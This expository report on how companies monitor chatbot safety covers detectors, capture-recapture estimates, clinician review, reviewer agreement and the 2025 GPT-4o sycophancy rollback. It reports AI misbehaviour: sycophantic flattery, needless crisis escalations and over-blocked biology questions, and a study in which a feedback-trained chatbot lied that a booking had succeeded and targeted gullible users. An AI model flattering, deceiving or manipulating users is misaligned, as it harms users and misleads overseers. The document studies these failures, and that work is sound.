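A STAT article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) argues that even if OpenAI's figures are imprecise, they imply that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress use a chatbot. That is probably right unless nearly all the flags were false, which OpenAI could have discovered by reading a few hundred flagged conversations. Conversations that the detector missed would be harder to notice, and they would make the true number larger.

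Counting users rather than messages can also magnify a detector's errors. If a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user, about 0.1% of people who send 100 harmless messages a week would be counted by mistake. That is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI did not explain how it estimated the number of users from messages, and it may well require stronger evidence than one flag.

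### Estimating the failures nobody found

Capture–recapture lets reviewers estimate the number of missed failures without reading tens of thousands of unflagged conversations. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. For a chatbot, user reports can serve as the first catch and the detector's flags as the second.

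Suppose users report 200 real failures, the detector finds 1,000, and 40 are on both lists. The detector found 40 of the 200 reported failures, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failures, there were 1,000 ÷ 0.20 = 5,000. The two lists together contain 1,160 different failures, so about 3,840 went unnoticed. Because the overlap is only 40, chance alone could put the estimated total between about 3,600 and 6,400.

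The method assumes that a failure reported by a user is no more likely than any other to be flagged by the detector. In practice, users and the detector probably both find blatant failures more easily. Suppose there are 10,000 failures, 1,000 blatant and 9,000 subtle. Users report 110 of the blatant failures and 90 of the subtle ones, while the detector flags 300 blatant and 700 subtle ones. If reports and flags are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 33 blatant and 7 subtle failures. The total is again 40, so the formula gives 5,000, half the true number.

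The estimate can also be too high if users mostly report failures that the detector can't recognise, because the two lists will then overlap too little. Before counting, reviewers must match each report to its conversation and remove false alarms from both lists. At a precision of 8%, they would have to read about 12,000 flags to confirm 1,000 failures.

A related formula uses the number of types seen exactly once and exactly twice to estimate how many remain unseen. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) applies it to a collection of documents. The sample contained 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice, so the estimated total was 391 + 336² ÷ (2 × 51), or about 1,498. A safety team could use the formula for types of failure. If most types in its records have appeared only once, it has probably missed many others.

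### Retraining a detector on reviewed conversations

Engineers can use reviewers' labels to improve the detector. Labelling randomly chosen conversations is inefficient when a harm is rare. Markov and colleagues, for example, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled. They therefore combined a random sample of OpenAI's traffic with texts that had high scores and texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classification was least certain and a human label was likely to improve the detector most.

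To test this approach, the researchers trained a detector on 6,000 public examples and improved it in three rounds. In each round, the detector scored 500,000 texts from real traffic, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. With the combined selection, 1.85% of the labelled texts involved self-harm, compared with 0.09% with purely random selection. Across all eight categories, the combined selection found 10 to 22 times as many unsafe examples. A sample chosen this way would greatly overstate how common unsafe texts are, so a company still needs a separate random sample to measure their prevalence.

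False alarms are also useful for training. An early version of OpenAI's detector labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful because it had learned to associate the words with abuse. OpenAI added 69,000 artificial examples, including pairs of similar sentences, one hateful and one harmless. This raised a combined measure of precision and recall for hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

Anthropic used a similar approach in 2026 on a detector for biological misuse. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the detector's rules with advice from experts, created new training data from those rules and retrained the detector. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic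 checked that the new detector still generally caught dangerous content, but it published no miss rate, so readers can't tell whether the new detector misses more dangerous content than the old one.

Retraining also changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer produce the same number of false alarms. Engineers have to choose a new threshold using labelled conversations kept out of training. Sometimes changing the threshold is enough without retraining, as when Grow Therapy changed its threshold for panic symptoms.

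Small teams may be able to repair a detector with few labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests a method that estimates when a detector's verdict is likely to be wrong and corrects it. The method repaired the detector in 79 of 100 test episodes, using 300 new labels per attempt and at most four attempts, plus 300 labels held back for checking. The monitoring system, however, reported a problem in 14 of 90 trials in which nothing had gone wrong.

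### Finding problems without a detector for them

A detector finds only the kinds of harm that its makers chose. To look for others, Anthropic uses Clio, a system that groups conversations by subject (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation without private details. Clio then converts the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones. Another model gives each group a title and description, and Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio placed 94% in the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

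To protect privacy, Clio normally discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Anthropic switches off both protections when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and a small number of authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts. Even with the protections on, the summaries may carry some risk, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone might extract private information from them.

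Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, it grouped requests for search-engine keywords from many accounts. None of the conversations broke the rules, but staff who investigated found a coordinated network and removed it. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

Tamkin and colleagues used the same groups to check Anthropic's detectors. They had Claude rate each conversation for signs of harm and looked for groups where its ratings differed from the detectors' results. The detectors wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people asking for help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. In a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the detectors flagged only 31% of the conversations.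 The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the detectors share.

Anthropic researchers started with about 4.5 million conversations for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and classified 2.9% as emotional or personal. With Clio, they noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship the user had not come for. They did not follow individual users over time, which made emotional dependence hard to study, and they left delusions for separate research.

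Clio is also unsuited to finding a single extreme case, because it is designed to find patterns across many conversations. Even if hundreds of patients were raising their own doses, it might group their conversations under a title such as "explain how anxiety medication works". Someone browsing the groups would notice the rising doses only if the summaries mentioned them.

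## Expert review of whole conversations

The surest way to notice that the man's dose has quadrupled is to read his whole conversation. Mental health companies ask psychologists and social workers to do this because the reader also has to know why the increase matters. These experts have limited time, so the company first has to choose which conversations they read.

### Choosing what to read

Clinicians at Grow Therapy review serious alerts first, since someone may still be in danger. They then read a larger share of the conversations with low automatic scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because otherwise they would learn what the detector misses only from complaints.

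Detectors can miss risk for reasons that are hard to predict. One user of Ash, the mental health chatbot that Stamatis and colleagues studied, made up a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours showed how close the user was to acting. Later messages contained only the code, and the detector did not flag them, although the chatbot recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A reviewer would also have needed the earlier messages to understand the later ones.

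A random sample can also help improve the screening. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used an automatic screen to pick out mental health conversations from a larger collection of medical ones. Clinicians then read a random control sample of 150 conversations without knowing how the screen had classified them, and found mental health conversations it had missed. The researchers wrote new screening instructions to recover such cases, including conversations in languages other than English.

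Stamatis and colleagues had psychologists read a random 600 of their 20,000 conversations with any flags hidden. The psychologists found a risk of suicide or self-harm in six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. But the other 19,400 could contain failures. The chance of finding no failure in *n* conversations falls to 5% when the true failure rate is about 3/*n*. The researchers could therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, which still allows for up to 100 failures in the 20,000. If only 500 conversations in a million were unsafe, a random sample of 600 would include at least one only about a quarter of the time.

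Reviewers also can't estimate the overall failure rate by pooling everything they read if they read a larger share of flagged conversations than of unflagged ones. Suppose a detector flags 4,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read 400 flagged conversations and find 100 failures, then read 600 unflagged ones and find 6. The flagged group should contain about 1,000 failures (25% of 4,000) and the unflagged group about 960 (1% of 96,000), so the estimated failure rate is just under 2%. Pooling the two samples would give 10.6% (106 failures in 1,000 conversations). Nearly half the estimated failures are in conversations the detector didn't flag, although reviewers found only six there.

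### The Grow Therapy study

Grow Therapy's clients use its AI coach between sessions with their therapists to reflect and practise skills. The coach's instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Scult and colleagues report on 352,649 conversations over about ten months. A separate language model scored all of them for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and psychologists and clinical social workers read some of them. These clinicians judged a conversation poor about four times as often when the model had flagged it as poor as when it had not.

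The scores clearly helped clinicians find poor conversations, but the researchers give no absolute rates. Clinicians may have judged 40% of the flagged conversations and 10% of the unflagged ones to be poor, or 4% and 1%. The researchers also don't say how many conversations the clinicians read or what share the model flagged. If it flagged 5% of all conversations, the flagged conversations contained only about 17% of the poor ones; if it flagged 20%, they contained half. Scult and colleagues write that the flags captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but readers can't check this without knowing the share flagged.

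According to the automatic scores, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations. This is weak evidence of safety, because a flattering coach could have the same effect.

The clinicians noticed that the safety system sometimes sent clients to crisis resources unnecessarily when they described symptoms of panic. On this platform, a serious alert pauses the conversation and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Someone who wanted help with a racing heart could therefore lose access to the coach and alarm the therapist. The reviewers concluded that the system was treating ordinary distress as a crisis, so the company adjusted its thresholds. A later evaluation found fewer needless interruptions and no decline in the detection of real concerns, though Scult and colleagues give no figures for either.

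Clinicians also noticed that the coach tended to side with clients when they complained about other people. In one of the company's mock conversations, for example, a client complains that a friend with bipolar disorder uses the diagnosis as an excuse to be mean. Over four replies, the coach calls the situation unhealthy, suggests keeping a distance and tells the client that "protecting yourself is the right call". It never asks how the friend might see things. The automatic evaluator rated the conversation good for empathy but unacceptable for flattery.

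The team traced the flattery partly to memory. As a conversation went on, the model took in more of the client's version of events and increasingly echoed the client's feelings. The company shortened the history the model receives, and the flattery scores improved measurably. The researchers don't report by how much, or whether the coach also lost useful information.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. Outsiders cannot verify either repair because the paper includes no absolute rates or transcripts.

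### The weekly review of MATRI

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), a team in India and the United States, use the same kind of reading more cautiously. Their paper, *MATRI*, describes a WhatsApp assistant of the same name that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies. The assistant launched in January 2026 on a platform that serves users in English, Hindi and Assamese.

Each week the team removes duplicate conversations and sets aside greetings and acknowledgements. Reviewers check the rest for missed emergencies, needless escalations and technical faults, such as a wrong calculation or a reply that ignores what the user said earlier. They write down recurring patterns, with examples and suggested changes.

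Jha and colleagues do not treat the results as a safety rate. The reviewers' risk labels are not clinical verdicts, and the team changed the procedure as it discovered new kinds of failure. If reviewers began checking due dates in March, the number of recorded failures would rise that month even if the assistant had not changed. Removing duplicates may also distort the count, since ten women who received the same bad answer might count as one failure.

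### Tracing a failure to its cause

Shortening the memory of Grow Therapy's coach reduced its flattery, but memory may not be the only cause, because language models in general tend to flatter.

To find out how much memory contributes, engineers could take 50 of the flattering conversations and regenerate the last reply in each ten times with the full history and ten times with only the last six messages. If the coach took the client's side in 60% of the replies with the full history and 35% with the short one, memory would explain part of the flattery, and the training or the instructions would probably explain the rest. The engineers would also need to test conversations in which the client is right, for instance about a violent partner, in case a shorter memory leads the coach to wrongly question the client's account.

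Jha and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by running 781 real questions through four versions of MATRI, with and without a search of medical guidelines, and with and without a safety check that answers urgent questions with texts written by experts. An automatic grader scored the replies from 1 (best) to 3. In the versions without the search, the safety check improved the score for flagging emergencies from 1.20 to 1.14. But it worsened the score for replying in the user's language from 1.24 to 1.83, because the experts' texts existed only in English. The team concluded that it needed translations of these texts.

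Sometimes the grader is at fault. An early version of MATRI's grader agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It marked down replies that admitted uncertainty, favored fluent claims without support, and treated Indian guidelines as errors. Agreement improved substantially after the team gave the grader the documents behind each reply and told it to check the claims against them. Training the assistant on the early scores might have taught it to sound confident when it lacked evidence.

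### Rubrics and levels of harm

Reviewers score conversations with a rubric, a list of criteria that describes what each score means. MATRI's experts began with four criteria: medical correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural fit. Their comments often described problems that fitted none of these, so the team expanded the list to 13. The new criteria overlapped so much that the scores became hard to interpret, and the team then settled on eight.

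One of the eight criteria is severity of harm. Reviewers assume that the user follows the reply exactly and rate the worst plausible result from 1, no meaningful harm, to 4, a critical risk such as a missed emergency. The reply to the man with the tablets might get top scores for correctness and for answering his question, but a 3 or 4 for severity. If reviewers averaged these scores, the reply could pass as fairly good. The rubric also has a category for replies where the assistant should have refused or escalated but did not.

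Reviewers tend to apply narrow criteria more consistently than broad ones. For example, two clinicians are more likely to agree on whether a reply mentioned a user's rising dose than on whether the reply was safe. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), scores for specific, observable behaviour were more reproducible than several of the general ratings.

Practice can also help. Before rating conversations for the study, each clinician in *K-Bench* (2026) rated five training transcripts alone and then discussed the disagreements with the research team.

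### How often reviewers agree

In 2025, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses for OpenAI, partly to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability.

Two reviewers would sometimes agree even if they guessed, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

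kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on the share of good responses. The next table uses 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, and assumes that both clinicians call the same share of responses good.

| | Half the responses are good | 80% are good |
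|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 74% | 74% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% |
| Kappa | 0.24 ÷ 0.50 = 0.48 | 0.06 ÷ 0.32 = 0.19 |
| Responses in 100 that each clinician calls bad | 50 | 20 |
| Responses in 100 that both call bad | 37 | 7 |

If each clinician rates 20 out of 100 responses as bad, the clinicians agree on only 7 of those 20, and the bad responses are the ones a safety team most needs to identify. OpenAI did not publish kappa or the share of responses that its clinicians considered desirable.

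Agreement has been higher or lower in other groups of clinicians. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a structured rubric to rate simulated conversations about suicide reached 0.77 on a coefficient similar to kappa. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians reached 0.55 over two rounds of practice and still disagreed about when a criterion applied. Raters also find it hard to agree on exact severity. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters chose the same level for only 59 of 94 items, but were within one level of each other on 89.

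The least encouraging results come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After a 90-minute practice session together, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages on eight factors. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from real differences between the replies, and the rest came from measurement error and disagreement between the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, and least about replies to people with ADHD.

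Much of the disagreement followed a consistent pattern. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for setting proper boundaries because they did not remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first nearly always gave a 2, so the average of 3 reflected neither view.

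Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve such differences. That is probably too pessimistic for a company, which can decide whether it wants the reminder, write the decision into the rubric and ask reviewers only whether the reminder is there. Reviewers would then mostly agree, although this would not show that the decision was right.

The psychologists who reviewed Ash's conversations had narrower questions to answer, namely whether a conversation showed a risk of suicide or self-harm and whether the chatbot had given crisis resources. They agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, a kappa of roughly 0.9, and a third psychologist settled the other 11.

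Researchers can also correct for some reviewers being stricter than others. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) subtracted each clinician's average score before comparing the ratings. This shows whether clinicians rank the replies in the same order, but not how many replies are harmful, because that depends on whose standard the company adopts.

### Reading everything or only a selection

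Some people want a clinician to check every reply before the user sees it. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) presents this kind of arrangement as an ethical commitment in which the clinician keeps authority and responsibility. Checking first also lets the clinician stop a bad reply before it reaches the user, whereas reading it a week later can protect only future users.

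Scult and colleagues argue that checking everything doesn't work at scale and may even make patients less safe. The first claim is less clear for a service the size of Grow Therapy's coach, which had about 1,160 conversations a day by their figures. If each took five minutes to read, about a dozen people working eight hours a day could read them all afterwards. Checking each reply before clients see it would be much harder, because they would have to wait for an answer, often outside office hours. Neither approach is realistic for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

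Second, they cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. In early experiments, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and pressed a button when it made a double jump. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 indexed studies of this decline in attention, but only four took place in real work. In one of these, radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, while in another, 16 operators did not get worse.

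People also miss things because they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes how searchers, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss far more targets when few are present. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that well under 1% of cancer screenings and baggage checks contain a target. Unsafe conversations may be rarer still. These studies used images, so their findings may not fully apply to reading.

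Doctors can also miss common errors when they check an AI's work. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which 20 doctors checked 18 AI-drafted messages to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. This was probably due more to trust in the AI than to the rarity of errors, since 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

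In a randomised trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on reasoning. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the loss at 14 to 18 percentage points and recommends that clinicians record their own judgment before seeing the model's. Reviewers of chatbot conversations could likewise rate each conversation before seeing its automatic score, as the clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* did.

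The evidence favours selection for most conversations, although none of these studies compared the two approaches on a chatbot. Selection also means that reviewers see failures more often. In the earlier example, one in every 2,000 randomly chosen conversations would be unsafe, compared with one in twelve of those the detector flagged.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations is still the kind of task people do badly, so reviewers may find no failures partly because they weren't paying attention. To check, a company could mix known failures into the sample. If reviewers found only eight of ten known failures, they probably missed some others too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends reviewing cases that show specific warning signs instead of a fixed share of all cases, but a company that dropped its random sample would no longer learn which warning signs were missing from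 its list.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching human control to the stakes. Under such a scheme, a person would approve the few actions that could do serious harm if they were wrong, and reviewers would read a selection of the rest. OpenAI already works this way when staff check an alert before ChatGPT notifies a trusted contact.

### Access to private conversations and the strain of reading them

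A reviewer who reads a whole conversation learns far more about the user than one who reads a single message, and may also learn about relatives and friends who never agreed to the review. Grow Therapy lets only designated quality reviewers and the client's own therapist read individual conversations. Clients may leave out things they don't want their therapist to read, and reviewers won't see those things either.

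Stamatis and colleagues used data that did not identify anyone. The users who agreed to share their conversations may differ from those who refused, for example in how distressed they are or how much they trust the company.

The psychologists could follow a user across sessions without knowing the user's name. In two of the three cases where Ash gave no crisis resources, they saw that it had given them to the same user in another session. A company can therefore protect users' identities and still look for failures that build up over several sessions, as long as it keeps each user's sessions linked.

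Reviewers can also be given more conversations than they can manage. The researchers set their stricter rule for the December review of Ash because the September review had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could sustainably read. The September data suggest that the stricter rule missed little. Among 318 conversations flagged in only one or two of the four runs, the psychologists had found none in which a user at risk received no crisis resources.

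Hours of reading about suicide and abuse may also distress reviewers or dull their reactions. Neither Scult nor Stamatis and their colleagues report how the work affected their reviewers. Reviewers who have grown used to such material may rate it more leniently, and the company could mistake this for an improvement in the chatbot. It could check for this by occasionally giving reviewers conversations they had rated months earlier.

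## Trial releases and user ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Experts can read conversations to see how a chatbot handled them. After changing the model, a company also needs to know whether the new version does better than the old one with the same kinds of users, and it can test this by giving the new version to some of them first. OpenAI did this in spring 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The trial went well, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its full release because the updated model flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions.

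### What a trial release can measure

An A/B test assigns users at random, so two large groups will be nearly alike in age, mood and reasons for using the chatbot, and the same news and holidays will affect both. A clear difference in how the groups behave is therefore very probably due to the new version. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because more people may talk about loneliness in December, for example, whichever version they use.

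In a staged release, the company gives the new version to a growing share of users and stops if something goes wrong. This limits how many people encounter a fault. But unless the company keeps a random group on the old version, it can only compare results from before and after the release.

Even with random assignment, a company learns only about the outcomes it measures. In 2025, OpenAI used small A/B tests to compare thumbs ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. The man with the tablets might have counted as a success on all three measures, because he got clear answers and kept coming back.

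Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Their New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They also describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use a chatbot more. But a company that treats daily use as a sign of quality will count these users as successes.

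A/B tests also measure common outcomes far more precisely than rare ones. Suppose each version has 50,000 users. If 40% return daily with the old version and 41% with the new one, the difference is about three times the usual chance variation, so the company can be confident it is real. But suppose the old version gives a seriously harmful reply to 15 users and the new one to 25. That is an increase of two-thirds, yet if the versions were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The test would therefore not settle whether the new version was more dangerous.

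A short test may also miss problems that take time to appear. Users who like flattery in the first week may find it irritating after a month, and emotional dependence may take months to develop. OpenAI did not publish how long it tested the April update or how many users took part.

### What happened in April 2025

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week after the release, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

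The engineers built many candidate versions and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one that staff called HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

The offline evaluations also looked good, but none that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but had not yet made this research part of the release process.

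Some of the staff who tried the model in informal sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that it felt slightly off. In OpenAI's account, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language, and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Managers had to weigh a few people's impressions against favourable numbers, and they released the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

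The following dates come from OpenAI, Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, which staff call GG |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release HH to all users |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and users soon complain of absurd flattery |
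| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback to GG begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have GG again, and chief executive Sam Altman expects paying users to have it later that day |

VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* names Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, and Clement Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, among those who warned about ChatGPT's behaviour. One user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could also have more serious effects, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and reinforcing negative emotions.

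The rollback to GG, the previous version, removed the worst version but did not end the flattery, because a rollback also restores the earlier version's faults. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by returning to a still older version.

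### How training on approval can reward flattery

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt. The training system scores each one and adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The result of the training depends on how much each score counts.

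Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for expected approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the candid reply gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, and the flattering one gets 0.66. If each counts for half, the candid reply gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75. The flattering reply scores higher whenever approval counts for more than a third of the total. Over many rounds, training would then make flattery more common, even though nobody had asked for it.

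This fits OpenAI's explanation that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In this example, a single change that raised the weight of approval from 20% to 30% would have been harmless, but two such changes together could have raised it above a third.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It believed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Engineers could separate the causes by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and comparing the results. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such a comparison.

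### What experiments show about approval

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had already studied whether training on people's preferences makes chatbots more sycophantic, at first with mixed results. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which scored replies by how likely people were to prefer them. The preference model sometimes scored a flattering reply above a more truthful one. When the researchers selected replies by this score, feedback on users' arguments became more flattering, but some other forms of sycophancy became less common.

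Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot directly on thumbs ratings from users played by other models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

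In another setting, users discussed problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful, it learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions included a hint about who was gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed it.

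Such a chatbot could do well in an A/B test. Suppose 98% of users like 60% of the replies from either version, and the other 2% like 50% of the old version's replies and 90% of the new version's. Overall approval rises from 59.8% to 60.6%, which looks like a small improvement. The standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity that Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran did not reveal the problem either. The chatbot trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored about the same as the original.

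The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by having another model remove bad conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but steered users away from booking in subtler ways. These results show that training on ratings can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it would do so with real people, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour.

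Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested people's reactions in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

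Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the flattering replies 9–15% higher. In the live conversations, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the flattering chatbot with similar questions. An A/B test that compared ratings and return visits would therefore have favoured the chatbot that worsened people's judgment. Cheng and colleagues found the harm because they also asked participants about the conflict.

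The participants had only one session and reported whether they intended to return, so the study does not show how they would behave over months. It also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism rather than the appeal of flattery. In that case, a company relying on ratings would still penalise a chatbot for telling users they were wrong.

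### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In some cases, users would be able to volunteer for an earlier trial. OpenAI had also promised, in its first account, to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

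OpenAI soon followed through on measuring sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the model in August, reports that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations likely to provoke flattery, the average score fell about 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the version that answers most questions. The slower reasoning version scored 0.040.

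OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The agreement between the offline and live results is encouraging, especially since random assignment makes it unlikely that a change in users or topics caused the live result.

The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI called the live results preliminary and gave neither a margin of error nor the starting rate of sycophancy. If 10% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, a 69% fall would leave about 3%, and if 1% were, it would leave about 0.3%. The company also did not say whether it used the same grader to train GPT-5 and to measure the result. If it did, GPT-5 might have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader detected. A grader that relied mainly on gushing language could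 miss flattering advice in a neutral tone, which Cheng and colleagues found affected people's judgment just as much.

OpenAI's A/B tests now cover harmful replies as well as popularity. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (OpenAI, 2025) reports early live results on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, with wide margins of error. GPT-5.1 Instant, a more conversational model, did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5 in both offline and live tests, although the live result was uncertain. OpenAI released the model anyway and promised to keep measuring after launch.

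Results from the two kinds of test differed more sharply in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an update to ChatGPT's everyday models. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies from the updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 3.3% for the previous production model. In the live experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and released the update.

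This is a better basis for a decision than OpenAI had in April 2025, when the live results mainly showed what users liked. But the company published neither the number of bad replies nor a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect an increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) had described a similar live check three months earlier. Both times, OpenAI planned to investigate why its offline and live results differed.

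None of these three later cards has a section on sycophancy. They cover emotional reliance, which overlaps with it, but a model can flatter someone's business plan without making them dependent on it for emotional support. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but readers of these cards can't tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

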